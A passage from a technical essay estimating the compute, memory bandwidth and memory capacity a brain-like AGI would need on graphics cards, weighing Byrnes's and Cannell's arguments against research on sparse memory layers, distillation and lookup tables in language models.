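Programmers often do use more memory to save time, but the amount of extra memory needed varies a great deal. Most of the room in the example is empty air. A tree that subdivides only the occupied regions might store five million cells on the surfaces of objects, at ten bytes each, or 50 MB. With eight branches at each fork, it reaches any of the billion positions in about ten steps. The tree is 50 times the size of the network, compared with 4,000 times for the full grid, and still avoids nearly all of the network's arithmetic. Nobody has worked out a comparable figure for a mind.

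The NeRF is also a poor example of a bandwidth problem. A 1 MB network fits in the chip's cache, and drawing a picture involves millions of positions, which can share each read of the weights. The compact version needs more arithmetic, but graphics cards have plenty of arithmetic capacity to spare. Beren suggests using that capacity by designing networks that do more computation with each weight, and sees no reason in principle why this wouldn't work. But Beren says that research on it seems either more neglected or less successful than research on bringing memory and computation together.

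A compact network that is too big for the cache uses bandwidth because the chip has to read all of it at every step, but it can still use less than a sparse one. At 100 updates a second, Cannell's brain-sized network reads about 1% of its synapses per update, which is 1 TB. A dense network smaller than 1 TB reads less per update, even though it reads every weight. Compressing the sparse network's 1e14 bytes more than a hundredfold would therefore save bandwidth as well as capacity. At Byrnes's revised ceiling of 100 GB, a dense network would read 10 TB a second, which ten RTX 4090s can supply.

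No one knows whether a brain-sized network could shrink that much and still work. The estimates of stored information are low enough to allow it, but they cover only what a person knows, not any extra connections the brain may need to use that knowledge. Beren points out that engineers can prune many weights from existing networks, which suggests that those weights were unnecessary. But Beren's conclusion is closer to Cannell's. He thinks the structure of the world is probably sparse, and that fitting dense networks to it on graphics cards is wasteful.

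Language models have since come to have more weights and use fewer of them at a time, as Cannell's principle would predict. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has about three times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses about an eleventh as many for each token. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate how many extra weights sparsity requires. Still, a threefold increase is small next to the brain's thousand synapses for each byte of Byrnes's 100 GB. Mixture-of-experts models also skip weights in large blocks, which suits a graphics card much better than skipping scattered synapses.

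### Copying the brain or rewriting it

Byrnes's main objection to the hundred cards is that a program doesn't need one virtual neuron for each real one. Joe Carlsmith similarly warns in his report for Open Philanthropy that the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's way. He therefore treats his brain-based estimates as evidence of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum needed.

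In December 2025, Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make the program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast. Yet in the 1990s, less faithful programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, though they generally needed patches for particular games and the picture wasn't always exact.

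The people who wrote those programs knew which details of the console were unnecessary for running a game. Nobody knows the equivalent for the brain, and Byrnes admits that it is very hard to judge which of its complexities matter.

Byrnes did sketch what a rewrite might look like, in an argument with the engineer who had estimated 68 TB for a brain model. The engineer said that every synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a strength and adds the result to a total, so a chip must do the same. Byrnes's counterexample was the model neuron in which ten neighbouring synapses have an effect only if they fire together. A program can check each such cluster with simple yes-or-no logic. Adding up signals from all over the cell would take more work and give the wrong answer, because distant synapses can't combine to trigger a cluster.

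Byrnes also suggested replacing groups of neurons with serial numbers. On one theory, the brain represents each thing by a random, sparse set of active neurons. If a concept is 100 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, then 100,000 synapses carry a signal every time it comes to mind. A program could give the concept a number instead, and 20 bits are enough to tell a million concepts apart. The program would still have to look up what the concept is linked to, so the saving depends on how many of those synapses repeat the same link. Byrnes says the memory and the number of operations would presumably change, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

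The engineer eventually agreed with him in part, writing that AI researchers will probably find something better than the brain's circuits, just as aircraft designers found something better than flapping wings for passenger planes. The engineer still doubted that an RTX 4090 would be enough, and suggested building an AGI from many specialised networks and loading only those the current task needs.

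### Thinking per operation

Byrnes also tests Cannell's principle against GPT-3. If the brain has so many synapses because they save operations, it should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does. Using rough numbers, Byrnes puts the cortex at 1e14 operations a second and assumes that a tenth of it does the kind of work GPT-3 does. A 0.3-second thought would then take 3e12 operations. He compares this with the 3e11 or so operations in one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, and concludes that GPT-3 gets ten times as much thinking from each operation.

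He adds that if the brain's operations do accomplish more than GPT-3's, then 1e14 operations a second is far too high an estimate of what an AGI needs. That would strengthen his case for a single card.

Cannell disputes both numbers. He puts the brain nearer 1e13 operations a second, which cuts the operations needed for the thought by a factor of ten. He also counts two operations for each of GPT-3's weights in each pass, or about 8e11 for the two passes.

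| Whose figures | Language cortex, 0.3 seconds | GPT-3, two passes | GPT-3's operations relative to the cortex's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 3e12 | 3e11 | One tenth |
| Cannell, brain at 1e13 a second | 3e11 | 8e11 | 2.7 times |
| Cannell, brain at 1e14 a second | 3e12 | 8e11 | About a quarter |

Cannell concludes that the two use roughly the same number of operations, given the uncertainty. His count for GPT-3 is better than Byrnes's figure of 3e11, which is too low to include the backward pass. At two operations per weight, the forward pass alone takes 3.5e11. But a system that isn't learning needs only the forward pass, and Byrnes's figure is about right for that.

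Equal numbers of operations still fit poorly with Cannell's principle, which implies that the sparse circuit should need far fewer. Byrnes, who uses his own higher count for the cortex, says that defending the principle would require believing that the brain's model of language is so much more complicated than GPT-3 that querying it takes far more operations even in its efficient form. He doesn't believe that, but accepts that reasonable people can disagree.

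The first of Cannell's two answers is that counting operations makes GPT-3 look better than it should, because a graphics card running it for a single user spends most of its time waiting for memory. But GPT-3 does no worse when the comparison uses bytes instead. At one byte per weight, a forward pass reads 175 GB. At one byte per synaptic event, the language cortex would read between 300 GB and 3 TB in 0.3 seconds. A single RTX 4090 has enough bandwidth for one pass of GPT-3 every 0.3 seconds, although holding the model would take eight cards.

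His other answer is that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data or less. He describes it as equivalent to a much larger dense model trained for a shorter time. A brain can easily form more synapses but collects experience slowly, while AI companies have plenty of text and too little memory. He estimates that the language cortex used 1e21 to 1e22 operations to learn, compared with 3e23 for GPT-3.

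The need to learn from little data is a more convincing explanation for the brain's size, but if it is correct, a system that has finished learning might not need to be so large. Byrnes calls the data-efficiency argument coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong, though he lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell criticised a draft of the essay.

Later language models make the comparison less clear. V4.1-Flash is far more capable than GPT-3 but does about 3.2e10 operations per token, not counting attention, which is a tenth of a GPT-3 forward pass. If one token still counts as a thought, the language cortex uses between 9 and 90 times as many operations. But if V4.1-Flash reasoned in writing at 20,000 tokens a minute, it would write 100 tokens in 0.3 seconds and do 3.2e12 operations. That matches Byrnes's figure for the cortex and is ten times Cannell's lower one. The brain might therefore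 use fewer operations per thought than a current reasoning model, depending on how many tokens make a thought.

### Holding the network takes more cards than reading it

Cannell's hundred cards would have the bandwidth for his network but nowhere near the capacity. Together they hold 2.4 TB, and 1e14 synapses at one byte each take up 100 TB. Dividing each demand by what one RTX 4090 supplies gives:

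$$\text{compute: } \frac{10^{14}}{8.26\times10^{13}} \approx 1.2 \qquad \text{bandwidth: } \frac{10^{14}}{1.008\times10^{12}} \approx 99 \qquad \text{capacity: } \frac{10^{14}}{2.4\times10^{10}} \approx 4{,}200$$

At human speed, capacity is the tighter limit by a factor of 42. The average synapse carries one signal a second, so it must be read once a second, while a card can read its whole memory 42 times a second. The network would need 4,200 cards to hold it but would use only about 2% of their bandwidth. Bandwidth would become the tighter limit only if the network ran at more than 42 times human speed. Data-centre chips give the same ratio, since the network would need 1,250 H100s for capacity and 30 for bandwidth.

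Cannell had come close to this result. *Brain Efficiency* says that a single 2021 graphics processor has enough compute to run a brain-sized circuit at low brain speeds but less than a thousandth of the memory, so about 1,000 processors are needed to hold it. In a discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that memory capacity limits the size of the model people can fit on a reasonable number of processors, while compute and bandwidth limit its speed. Beren similarly compares an H100's 80 GB with the brain's synapses, but counts only 1 to 10 trillion of them. At a byte each, those would fit on 13 to 125 H100s.

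The result depends on how many bits each synapse takes and how often the program reads it:

| Assumption | Cards for bandwidth | Cards for capacity | Speed at which bandwidth becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per synapse, read once a second | 99 | 4,200 | 42 times human |
| One byte, read once every ten seconds | 10 | 4,200 | 420 times human |
| One bit per synapse, read once a second | 12 | 520 | 42 times human |
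| One bit stored, but one byte moved for each signal | 99 | 520 | 5 times human |
| One byte, every synapse read 100 times a second | 9,900 | 4,200 | 0.4 times human |

Byrnes thinks the average synapse carries a signal about once every ten seconds, which would make bandwidth even less of a problem. The figure of one bit per synapse has some support. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether some synapses in the cortex are either on or off, and *Brain Efficiency* notes that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well but can run on far fewer. Using one bit cuts both card counts by a factor of eight and leaves the crossover at 42 times human speed. The crossover falls to about five times human speed only if each signal still moves a whole byte, for instance because the program also has to update a running total for the receiving neuron.

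Even 520 cards is probably too few for a one-bit network, because the program also has to store which neurons are connected. If only a tenth of the possible local connections exist, recording which ones takes nearly 5 bits per synapse, even with the best encoding. With one more bit for each synapse's strength, the network needs about 3,000 cards.

Memory capacity remains the limit at human speed even with a much higher estimate of the brain's arithmetic. The researcher known as davidad argued for 1,000 operations per synapse per second, a thousand times Byrnes's guess. That would take about 1,200 RTX 4090s at 32-bit precision, well below the 4,200 needed for capacity. But compute would overtake capacity as the limit at about 3.5 times human speed, long before bandwidth would.

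Only the last row of the table reverses the result. If the program can't skip silent synapses and has to read all of them 100 times a second, the read frequency is 100, and bandwidth is already the tighter limit at human speed. The same is true of any dense network that updates 100 times a second. A compact dense network of 1 TB would need 42 cards for capacity and 99 for bandwidth. Bandwidth would limit it, as Cannell warned, but it would run on about a fortieth of the cards that his sparse network needs.

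## Whether learning during use needs a large store

The brain may have so many synapses because it needs to learn from little data, and an AGI would still need to do that once it was running. Today's language models mostly keep the same weights during use and get new facts from the prompt or from files they search. Byrnes thinks changing the weights during use, or *online learning*, is "absolutely critical" for a real AGI, though he says few people seem to agree with him. If he is right, an AGI can't finish learning first and then shrink to a compact store. In June 2024 he added a correction to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, saying he had been sloppy about the difference between the useful information a memory holds and the room it has for learning.

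### Keeping count for unlikely hypotheses

A model can have a huge capacity and hold almost no useful information. Byrnes's example is a language model with 100 billion random weights that has trained on a single token. He had trouble seeing why so much spare capacity would help a learner, but eventually suggested that a small part of the cortex might hold the model of the world that a person believes and acts on. The rest, the *hypothesis store*, might hold "a zillion zany little possible hypotheses", nearly all of them false, each with a tiny credence (degree of belief) in case evidence for it builds up.

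Suppose a hypothesis starts with odds of one in a billion. It needs about 30 bits of evidence to reach even odds, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion. If each relevant experience supplies half a bit, that takes 60 experiences, which might be spread over years. A learner will eventually notice the pattern if it keeps a running total of the evidence, but never if it discards the total after each experience because the hypothesis is still very unlikely. Since the learner can't tell in advance which hypothesis will turn out to be true, it has to keep a total for each one.

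Byrnes thinks this would explain why training a large network and then *distilling* it (training a smaller network to imitate it) works better than training a small network from the start. Once training is over, the tiny credences are noise and can be deleted. But deleting them from a system that is still learning would erase its progress on every half-supported hypothesis.

### What extra weights do for a learner

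In 2023, a reader suggested that brains are oversized because the extra size helps them learn from less data. Byrnes found a thousandfold excess implausible but was open to persuasion. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) have since measured the effect in language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, so that much text suits a network of 10 million weights. Their largest network had 1.4 billion, 140 times as many.

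With standard settings, the 1.4-billion-weight network did worse than one with 600 million, because it fitted the quirks of its training text. The team then raised *weight decay*, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. After that, every increase in size helped. They describe the result with the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions and the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token.

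So spare capacity helps when data is scarce, but the benefit soon runs out. According to the formula, the 1.4-billion-weight network is already within 0.04 of the lowest loss that any single network could reach, and making it ten times larger would lower its loss by only about 0.03. The 1.4-billion-weight network learned as much as the standard method would have learned from 2.09 times the data. The team estimates that averaging the predictions of infinitely many infinitely large networks would raise this to 5.17 times.

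The brain is much further from the usual rule. At 20 tokens per connection, 1e14 synapses would need 2e15 tokens, which would take a person about 20 million years to take in at three tokens a second. After 30 years at that rate, a person would have about 700,000 times as many synapses as the rule recommends. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI, has argued along these lines that the brain is the right size for a lifetime of millions of years. Byrnes suspects this is partly right, but doubts that the brain's real capacity is nearly large enough for such a lifetime.

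Kim and colleagues measured gains far smaller than the hundredfold saving in data that Cannell credits to the brain, so size alone probably explains only a small part of that saving. But they tested small networks on text, and a brain-like learning algorithm might benefit more from the extra size.

Their results also suggest that the extra weights may serve a different purpose from the one Byrnes describes. Averaging just three separately trained networks of 300 million weights gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. They cite the explanation that several features of a text often predict the same thing, and that a single network tends to settle on one feature while separately trained networks find different ones. On that account, the extra weights hold several useful descriptions of the world, whereas almost all the hypotheses in Byrnes's store are false.

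### Distillation and lottery tickets

Kim and colleagues also tried distillation. They averaged eight networks of 300 million weights each, used the group to generate text, and trained a new 300-million-weight network on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the group and 3.57 for the best network of its size they had trained directly. It kept 83% of the group's advantage with an eighth of the weights. Byrnes would expect this if most of a large learner's weights are unnecessary once learning is over, though an eightfold reduction is small next to the thousandfold gap between 100 TB and 100 GB.

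Another of their experiments fits his explanation less well. When a single 300-million-weight network taught a new network of the same size, the student outperformed its teacher and roughly matched the limit for a single network of any size. The experiment used no large network, so the gain can't have come from discarding a large network's spare hypotheses.

Distillation also doesn't always beat direct training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained networks of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a student given enough data or computing does no better than a network trained directly. If someone wants only one small network and would have to train the teacher too, direct training is the better use of computing. A stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. They also report that researchers disagree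 about whether distillation works because the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers contain useful information, because imitation reduces noise in learning, or for some other reason.

The two studies differ mainly in that Busbridge and colleagues had plenty of text and limited computing, while Kim's team had limited text and plenty of computing. An AGI learning a new job would be closer to Kim's case, because it might see only a few dozen examples of what its employer wants.

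Byrnes also points to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could learn the task equally well by itself. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) concludes that the evidence strongly supports it. To find the small network, researchers in the original experiments trained the whole network and removed the least useful weights. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. Despite much effort, nobody has found a practical way to pick the right weights before training.

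This supports part of Byrnes's picture, because a learner that can't tell which weights it will need has to start with all of them. It doesn't show that the other weights stored counts of anything. The experiments also cover only networks that learn one task and stop. An AGI that had pruned itself to a winning ticket for its present knowledge might have no spare weights for learning the next subject.

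### Whether the store could be implicit

A learner might be able to behave as if it kept all those hypotheses without storing them. The same reader had mentioned the *neural tangent kernel*, a theory of how networks with infinitely many neurons learn. Byrnes pointed out that people do calculations with it on finite computers by reformulating the problem. He guessed that if a network can be compressed by 99.9%, there is probably some way to make the same updates directly on the compressed version.

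Kernel methods avoid storing the network's weights by comparing training examples with each other. The reader replied that training time grows with the square of the number of examples. Ten million examples make about 50 trillion pairs. The method therefore saves memory but requires more computation, the sort of trade-off Cannell calls unavoidable. Byrnes's guess could still be right about some other method, but he doesn't name one.

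### Byrnes's reply in numbers

Byrnes did not change his probabilities, partly because he guesses that adjusting the credences matters for less than 1% of the spikes passing through synapses. For the rest, an AGI could ignore the unlikely hypotheses and look up its main beliefs in a much smaller structure built for inference (using knowledge rather than acquiring it).

One of his reasons is that he thinks a part of the cortex changes itself only when something there is surprising or confusing. He also thinks that most spikes serve inference and have nothing to do with learning. He cites no measurement for the 1%. He adds that he was already worried he was missing something in Cannell's position, and that the idea mostly helped him say what it might be, namely that memory bandwidth is a huge constraint after all.

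An AGI that takes 20 steps a second and reads a 10 GB active belief store at each step moves 200 GB a second, a fifth of what one RTX 4090 can supply. If the hypothesis store accounts for about 1% of the bytes moved, it adds 2 GB a second. Byrnes doesn't say how large the hypothesis store would be, but one byte for each of the brain's synapses gives 100 TB. At 2 GB a second, the AGI would take 14 hours to access each of those bytes once.

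The 2 GB figure depends on what the 1% refers to. Byrnes counts spikes, and 1% of the brain's 1e13 to 1e14 spikes a second would be 100 GB to 1 TB a second, rather than 2 GB, if each spike moves one byte. The program would need even more bandwidth if each piece of evidence changed every credence in the store, because it would then have to read and rewrite all 100 TB.

| How the AGI uses a 100 TB hypothesis store | Bytes moved per second | RTX 4090s for bandwidth | RTX 4090s for capacity |
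|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the bytes read from the active store | 2 GB | 0.002 | 4,200 |
| 1% of the brain's spikes, one byte each | 100 GB to 1 TB | 0.1 to 1 | 4,200 |
| Every credence updated at 1% of steps, or once every five seconds | 40 TB | 40 | 4,200 |
| Every credence updated at all 20 steps a second | 4,000 TB | 4,000 | 4,200 |

Even in the last row, the cards that hold the store have just enough bandwidth to update it. Byrnes is therefore right that the hypothesis store needn't create a bandwidth problem, even if his 1% is much too low. But the store still takes up 100 TB, which a gaming PC with one card can't hold. He expects future researchers to have many ways to ease a memory bottleneck, but doesn't say which. The obvious one is to move the store to cheaper, slower memory. The 1% would then matter a great deal, because 2 GB a second is a modest demand compared with 40 TB a second.

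### How few weights an update has to change

Ordinary training is closer to the bottom of that table, since it adjusts every weight at every step. It also needs extra capacity. AdamW, a standard training method, keeps two running averages for each weight, and the program must also hold the size of each correction. If these values have the same precision as the weights, training a 10 GB store takes about 40 GB, which won't fit on an RTX 4090.

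Training all the weights also causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new lessons overwrite old knowledge. One remedy is to keep rehearsing old material, but the system must then store that material and go through more of it as its experience grows. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried changing far fewer weights. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights with a *memory layer*. This layer has a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers, or about 2 GB in all at 16-bit precision. For each token, the model runs four searches and mixes the contents of the 32 best-matching slots from each, so it reads about 0.01% of the slots. The layer works much like a mixture of experts with a million tiny experts.

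When the model learns something, it updates only the slots that the new material uses heavily and other text seldom uses. It gives each slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log\frac{1001}{b(i)+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new material used the slot and $b(i)$ is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text used it. A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, however often the new material needs it, so the model leaves general skills such as grammar alone.

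The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, giving it many paraphrases of each. Updating 500 slots at a time, or 0.05% of them, was enough. They compared this with full training and with *low-rank adapters*, which leave the original weights alone and add a pair of thin tables beside each large one. The adapters contain few numbers, but every token passes through them, so a new fact can disturb unrelated knowledge. After learning the facts to a similar level, the models' scores on a different set of questions had fallen by:

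| Method | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| Full training | 89% |
| Low-rank adapters | 71% |
| Sparse memory updates | 11% |

To learn from documents, in this case paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, the team updated more slots, 10,000 at a time, or 1% of the store. Byrnes's figure is also 1%, but it is about how often the brain needs to learn, not how much of the store an update changes.

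The model can learn some facts by changing a tiny share of its store. After changing 25 slots, it could name the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*. At 16-bit precision, those slots hold about 51 KB of numbers, which is hundreds of times the size of a sentence stating the fact in under 60 characters. This gives some support to Cannell's view that a memory that works well is never compact.

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers in an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which is small enough for consumer hardware. They retrained the new layers on general conversations until the model worked properly again. They also tried a rule for choosing slots that favoured those the new material used unexpectedly often compared with ordinary text. On one set of trivia questions, this rule caused slightly more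 forgetting than the earlier scoring rule, and on another it made learning more stable. Both rules did better than full training, which made the model worse at mathematical word problems.

This loosely resembles Byrnes's idea that the cortex changes only where something surprises it. In this experiment, however, surprise determines which slots change, and the model still updates on every batch. Neither study tests how often a system can skip learning altogether.

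Both studies also used facts that someone had stated outright. The hypothesis store is meant to accumulate weak evidence over a long time for things nobody has suggested. A model that freezes all but 500 slots accumulates no evidence for the hypotheses in the rest. Lin and colleagues plan next to try larger models and harder tasks, such as improving at programming through experience. Their results show that a system can learn facts without touching most of its store, which makes the first rows of the bandwidth table more plausible. But the system may still need the untouched part, because the next fact may need different slots.

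### Three hundred clones

Learning during use also changes the trade-offs of running many copies. Byrnes and Cannell discussed copies in an exchange about a future graphics processor with as much computing power as a brain but 1/300 of the memory. Holding one brain-sized AGI would take 300 such processors, which together could do 300 brains' worth of arithmetic. As Byrnes understood it, Cannell proposed running 300 clones at human speed, thinking 300 different thoughts, and repeatedly merging the results into one working memory. Byrnes doubted that 300 thoughts would achieve much more than one if they all had to fit into a single working memory. He asked whether it wouldn't be better to run one AGI at 300 times human speed, with each processor simulating its own region of the brain.

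Cannell replied that the memory couldn't supply data fast enough, because processors running one mind on one thought make too little use of each number they fetch. He expected the 300 processors to run, at best, a single brain in real time. He didn't think the links between the processors were the main problem.

He saw three ways to get more reuse, each with a drawback:

- Convolutional networks reuse their weights across a picture, but this is too restrictive for the higher regions of a brain.
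- Clones can share each read of the weights, but every clone needs memory for its own recent experience, which is costly unless it can be compressed.
- Language models can process many moments of a text together during training, but this limits how far each thought can build on the one before.

On today's chips, a network that fills the memory can run at only about 0.4 times human speed if the program must read all of it 100 times per simulated second. This supports Cannell. Skipping silent synapses would raise the limit to 42 times human speed, well below the 300 times that Byrnes hoped for.

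### Copies that learn separately

The clones can share reads only while they have the same weights. If each one learns from its own work by changing all its weights a little, they soon become different networks. Each then needs its own store, and the chip has to read every store separately. In Cannell's setup, 300 clones with different weights would need 90,000 processors just to store those weights.

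Sparse updates allow a compromise in which all the copies share one set of weights and each keeps a private list of changes. In an invented case, 92 copies of an AGI with a 100 GB store run at 20 steps a second on Nvidia's B200s, and each step reads the shared store once for all the copies, plus each copy's private changes.

| What each copy has of its own | Total memory | Bytes read per second | B200s for capacity | B200s for bandwidth |
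|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 GB | 2 TB | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 GB of changes | 192 GB | 3.8 TB | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 GB of changes | 1,020 GB | 20 TB | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| A full store | 9,200 GB | 184 TB | 48 | 23 |

All 92 copies fit on one chip if each has 1 GB of private changes, compared with 48 chips if each has a separate store. Capacity is the tighter limit in every row, because every byte is read 20 times a second and the chip could read it 42 times. A memory layer would further reduce the bandwidth needed, since a copy would read only the few private slots that matched its current thought.

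How long the changes stay small depends on how efficiently the system records them. A copy that learned one fact a minute for 16 hours a day, and changed 500 new slots of the size Lin's team used for each fact, would accumulate about 1 GB in a day. At 25 slots per fact, reaching 1 GB would take 20 days. If the copy stored new knowledge at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister measured in people, with no wasted space, it would take 38 years. At the least efficient end of this range, the owner would have to compress the copies' changes or merge them into the shared weights almost every night, and merging gets difficult when two copies have changed the same slot in different ways.

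Whether copies can share memory matters much more if each also needs a hypothesis store. A single 100 TB store takes about 520 B200s. If a day's experience changes only a few of the credences, the copies can share that store and each keep a short private list of changes, as they do with their beliefs. If it shifts all of them slightly, each copy needs its own store, and 92 copies need about 48,000 chips.

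## Keeping rarely used knowledge in slower memory

A 100 TB store needs 520 B200s only if all of it has to be in the fast memory beside a processor. Servers and PCs also have host memory, which is larger and slower, and solid-state drives, which are larger and slower still. Host memory costs 10 to 100 times as much per byte as a drive, according to *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (Huang and Liu, 2026).

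The difficulty is that the link between the graphics card and the rest of the PC is slow. An RTX 4090 reads its own memory at 1,008 GB a second but can fetch only about 32 GB a second over that link. Suppose a mind with Byrnes's revised store of 100 GB keeps 20 GB on the card and 80 GB in host memory. At 20 steps a second, the card can fetch 1.6 GB per step, or 2% of what is in host memory. A step that needed more than that would run late, so the design depends on Byrnes's claim that most knowledge lies dormant during any one thought. The mind would also have to work out which 2% it needed early enough for the data to arrive.

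Several recent language models divide their weights this way, into a small core used constantly and a large store read sparingly. These models are the closest thing to a test of Byrnes's argument.

### A small model with a large memory bank

Researchers at Apple built one such model (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*). It combines a small *anchor model*, which is always in use, with a much larger *memory bank* of extra weights. For each question, the system fetches a small part of the bank and adds it to the anchor.

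Before training, the team sorted 3.2 billion web documents by subject. An existing program described each document by a list of 384 numbers, as in approximate nearest-neighbour search. The team divided the documents into 16 clusters, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until there were four levels, with 65,536 clusters at the lowest. A cluster can have its own block of weights in the bank. (The main models have blocks at only the top three levels.)

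To find the right blocks, the program compares a question with the averages of the 16 largest clusters, picks the closest one, and repeats this with the 16 clusters inside it. Four levels take 64 comparisons. A question about tungsten might lead to a broad block on science, a narrower one on chemistry and a narrower one on metals. The program adds these blocks to the anchor's feed-forward layers, where they stay while the model writes its answer.

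The division also reduces catastrophic forgetting. A block at the third level learns from only about one in 4,096 documents, and these cover similar subjects, so unrelated material is less likely to overwrite the rare facts in it.

To check that the choice of block mattered, the team also tested each anchor with a general block of the same size, which stayed fixed across questions. The specific-knowledge tests include trivia and science exams. The common-knowledge tests include answering questions about a given passage and working out what a pronoun refers to.

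| Anchor model | Extra block | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights | General | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| 160 million weights | Fetched by subject | 40.3% | 48.7% |
| 410 million weights | General | 41.8% | 55.5% |
| 410 million weights | Fetched by subject | 45.9% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion weights | General | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 1.4 billion weights | Fetched by subject | 54.9% | 64.5% |

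The smallest model fetches 18 million weights from a bank of 4.6 billion. It scores 40.3% on specific knowledge, close to the 41.1% of a regular model that has 410 million weights, more than twice its size, and trained on as much text. It falls further behind on common knowledge, scoring 48.7% against the regular model's 53.2%.

The model with the memory bank uses 43% as many weights at a time as the regular model but stores nearly 12 times as many in all. Cannell says this trade-off between reading less and storing more is unavoidable. It would be a poor one if the whole bank had to be in fast memory, but the bank can be kept on disk, where its 4.6 billion weights take up only 9 GB.

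The bank helps most with rare facts. The team asked for the atomic numbers of the elements, which they grouped by how often web text mentions them. On the rarest group, the regular 1.4-billion-weight model was right 17% of the time, and the version with a bank was right 83% of the time. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut the 410-million-weight model's accuracy on the elements from 70% to 20%, which shows that the knowledge is stored there. A model that fetches the wrong block can't use the answer, even though it is stored elsewhere in the bank.

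Fetching adds little time because it happens rarely. On an H100 with the bank in host memory, choosing the blocks for the largest model took 7 milliseconds and fetching them took 23. Writing 40 tokens took 1,070 milliseconds in total, 5% longer than without a bank. The fetched blocks hold 153 million weights, or about 306 MB at 16-bit precision, so they crossed the link to the GPU at roughly 13 GB a second. A longer answer would spread the same delay over more tokens.

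A conversation that kept changing subject would repeat the loading delay, though not always in full. When the subject shifts from one element to another, the broad blocks mostly stay the same and only the narrow ones change. For a hypothetical device with the bank on an external disk, Pouransari and colleagues calculate that swapping the narrow blocks would take 47 milliseconds, compared with 198 for a bank without levels.

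An AGI could also store its rare knowledge as ordinary text and look it up. The team tried this by pasting retrieved Wikipedia passages in front of each question. That raised the 1.4-billion-weight model's score on specific knowledge from 46.9% to 49.2%, while the bank raised it to 52.4%. The team used a simple retrieval system and expects a better one to help more. The 410-million-weight model scored higher with both the bank and Wikipedia than with either alone.

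### A table addressed by the last few words

Apple's model selects its blocks once per question. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, describes *Engram*, a design that makes a new selection for every token, but by a rule simple enough for the computer to apply in advance.

They argue that language models waste computation working out facts they could look up. When a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers interpret "Wales" as a country, the next few connect it with a title, and only the sixth layer identifies Diana. The phrase nearly always means the same person, so a table could supply the answer at once.

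Engram does this in three stages:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It puts each sequence through eight hash formulas, and each formula gives the number of a row in a large table.
2. It fetches those 16 rows, each a short list of learned numbers, and joins them together.
3. It compares the result with the model's current state and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, called the gate. If the rows don't suit the context, the gate is close to zero.

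The gate is needed because there are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. In the trained model, the gate opened at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

A row's number depends only on the text so far, not on anything the model calculates. The computer can therefore work out which rows a token needs before the first layer starts, and fetch them while the early layers run.

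Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model's weights to put in the table. They moved inactive weights from a mixture of experts into the table, keeping the total number of weights and the number active per token the same. Models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion weights did best with 20–25% of the inactive weights in the table. With about 60% in the table, the model was only as good as one with no table, and with more it was worse. A table can't replace most of the experts, because it returns the same entry for the same few words whatever the rest of the text is about.

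Enlarging the table without changing the experts keeps improving the model. In tests on a 3-billion-weight model with tables of 258,000 to 10 million slots, each doubling reduced the loss by about the same amount without increasing the arithmetic per token. But each doubling also requires adding twice as much memory as the last, so large tables make sense only where memory is cheap.

To measure how much using cheaper memory slows a model, Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion weights in a server's host memory and ran models of 4 billion and 8 billion weights on an Nvidia H800. Every lookup had to cross the link between the host memory and the chip. The smaller model generated 1.9% fewer tokens a second than it did without a table, and the larger one 2.8% fewer. The table had more than 12 times as many weights as the larger model but took up no permanent space on the chip.

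DeepSeek used the design in V4.1-Flash, which has two tables with 196 billion weights in total. The second and fifteenth of its 40 layers each read one table. This version also looks up sequences of four tokens, so each of these two layers fetches 24 rows. The tables hold 27% of the model's inactive weights, slightly more than the best share in the earlier experiments.

By Huang and Liu's figures, the tables take up 203 GB and the rest of the model about 307 GB, so moving the tables out of fast memory reduces what the chips must hold by 40%. That is useful, but a mind with a 100 TB hypothesis store would need a far larger reduction.

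### Meeting the deadline

Moving a table out of fast memory slows the model down only if the rows arrive late. They arrive in time if

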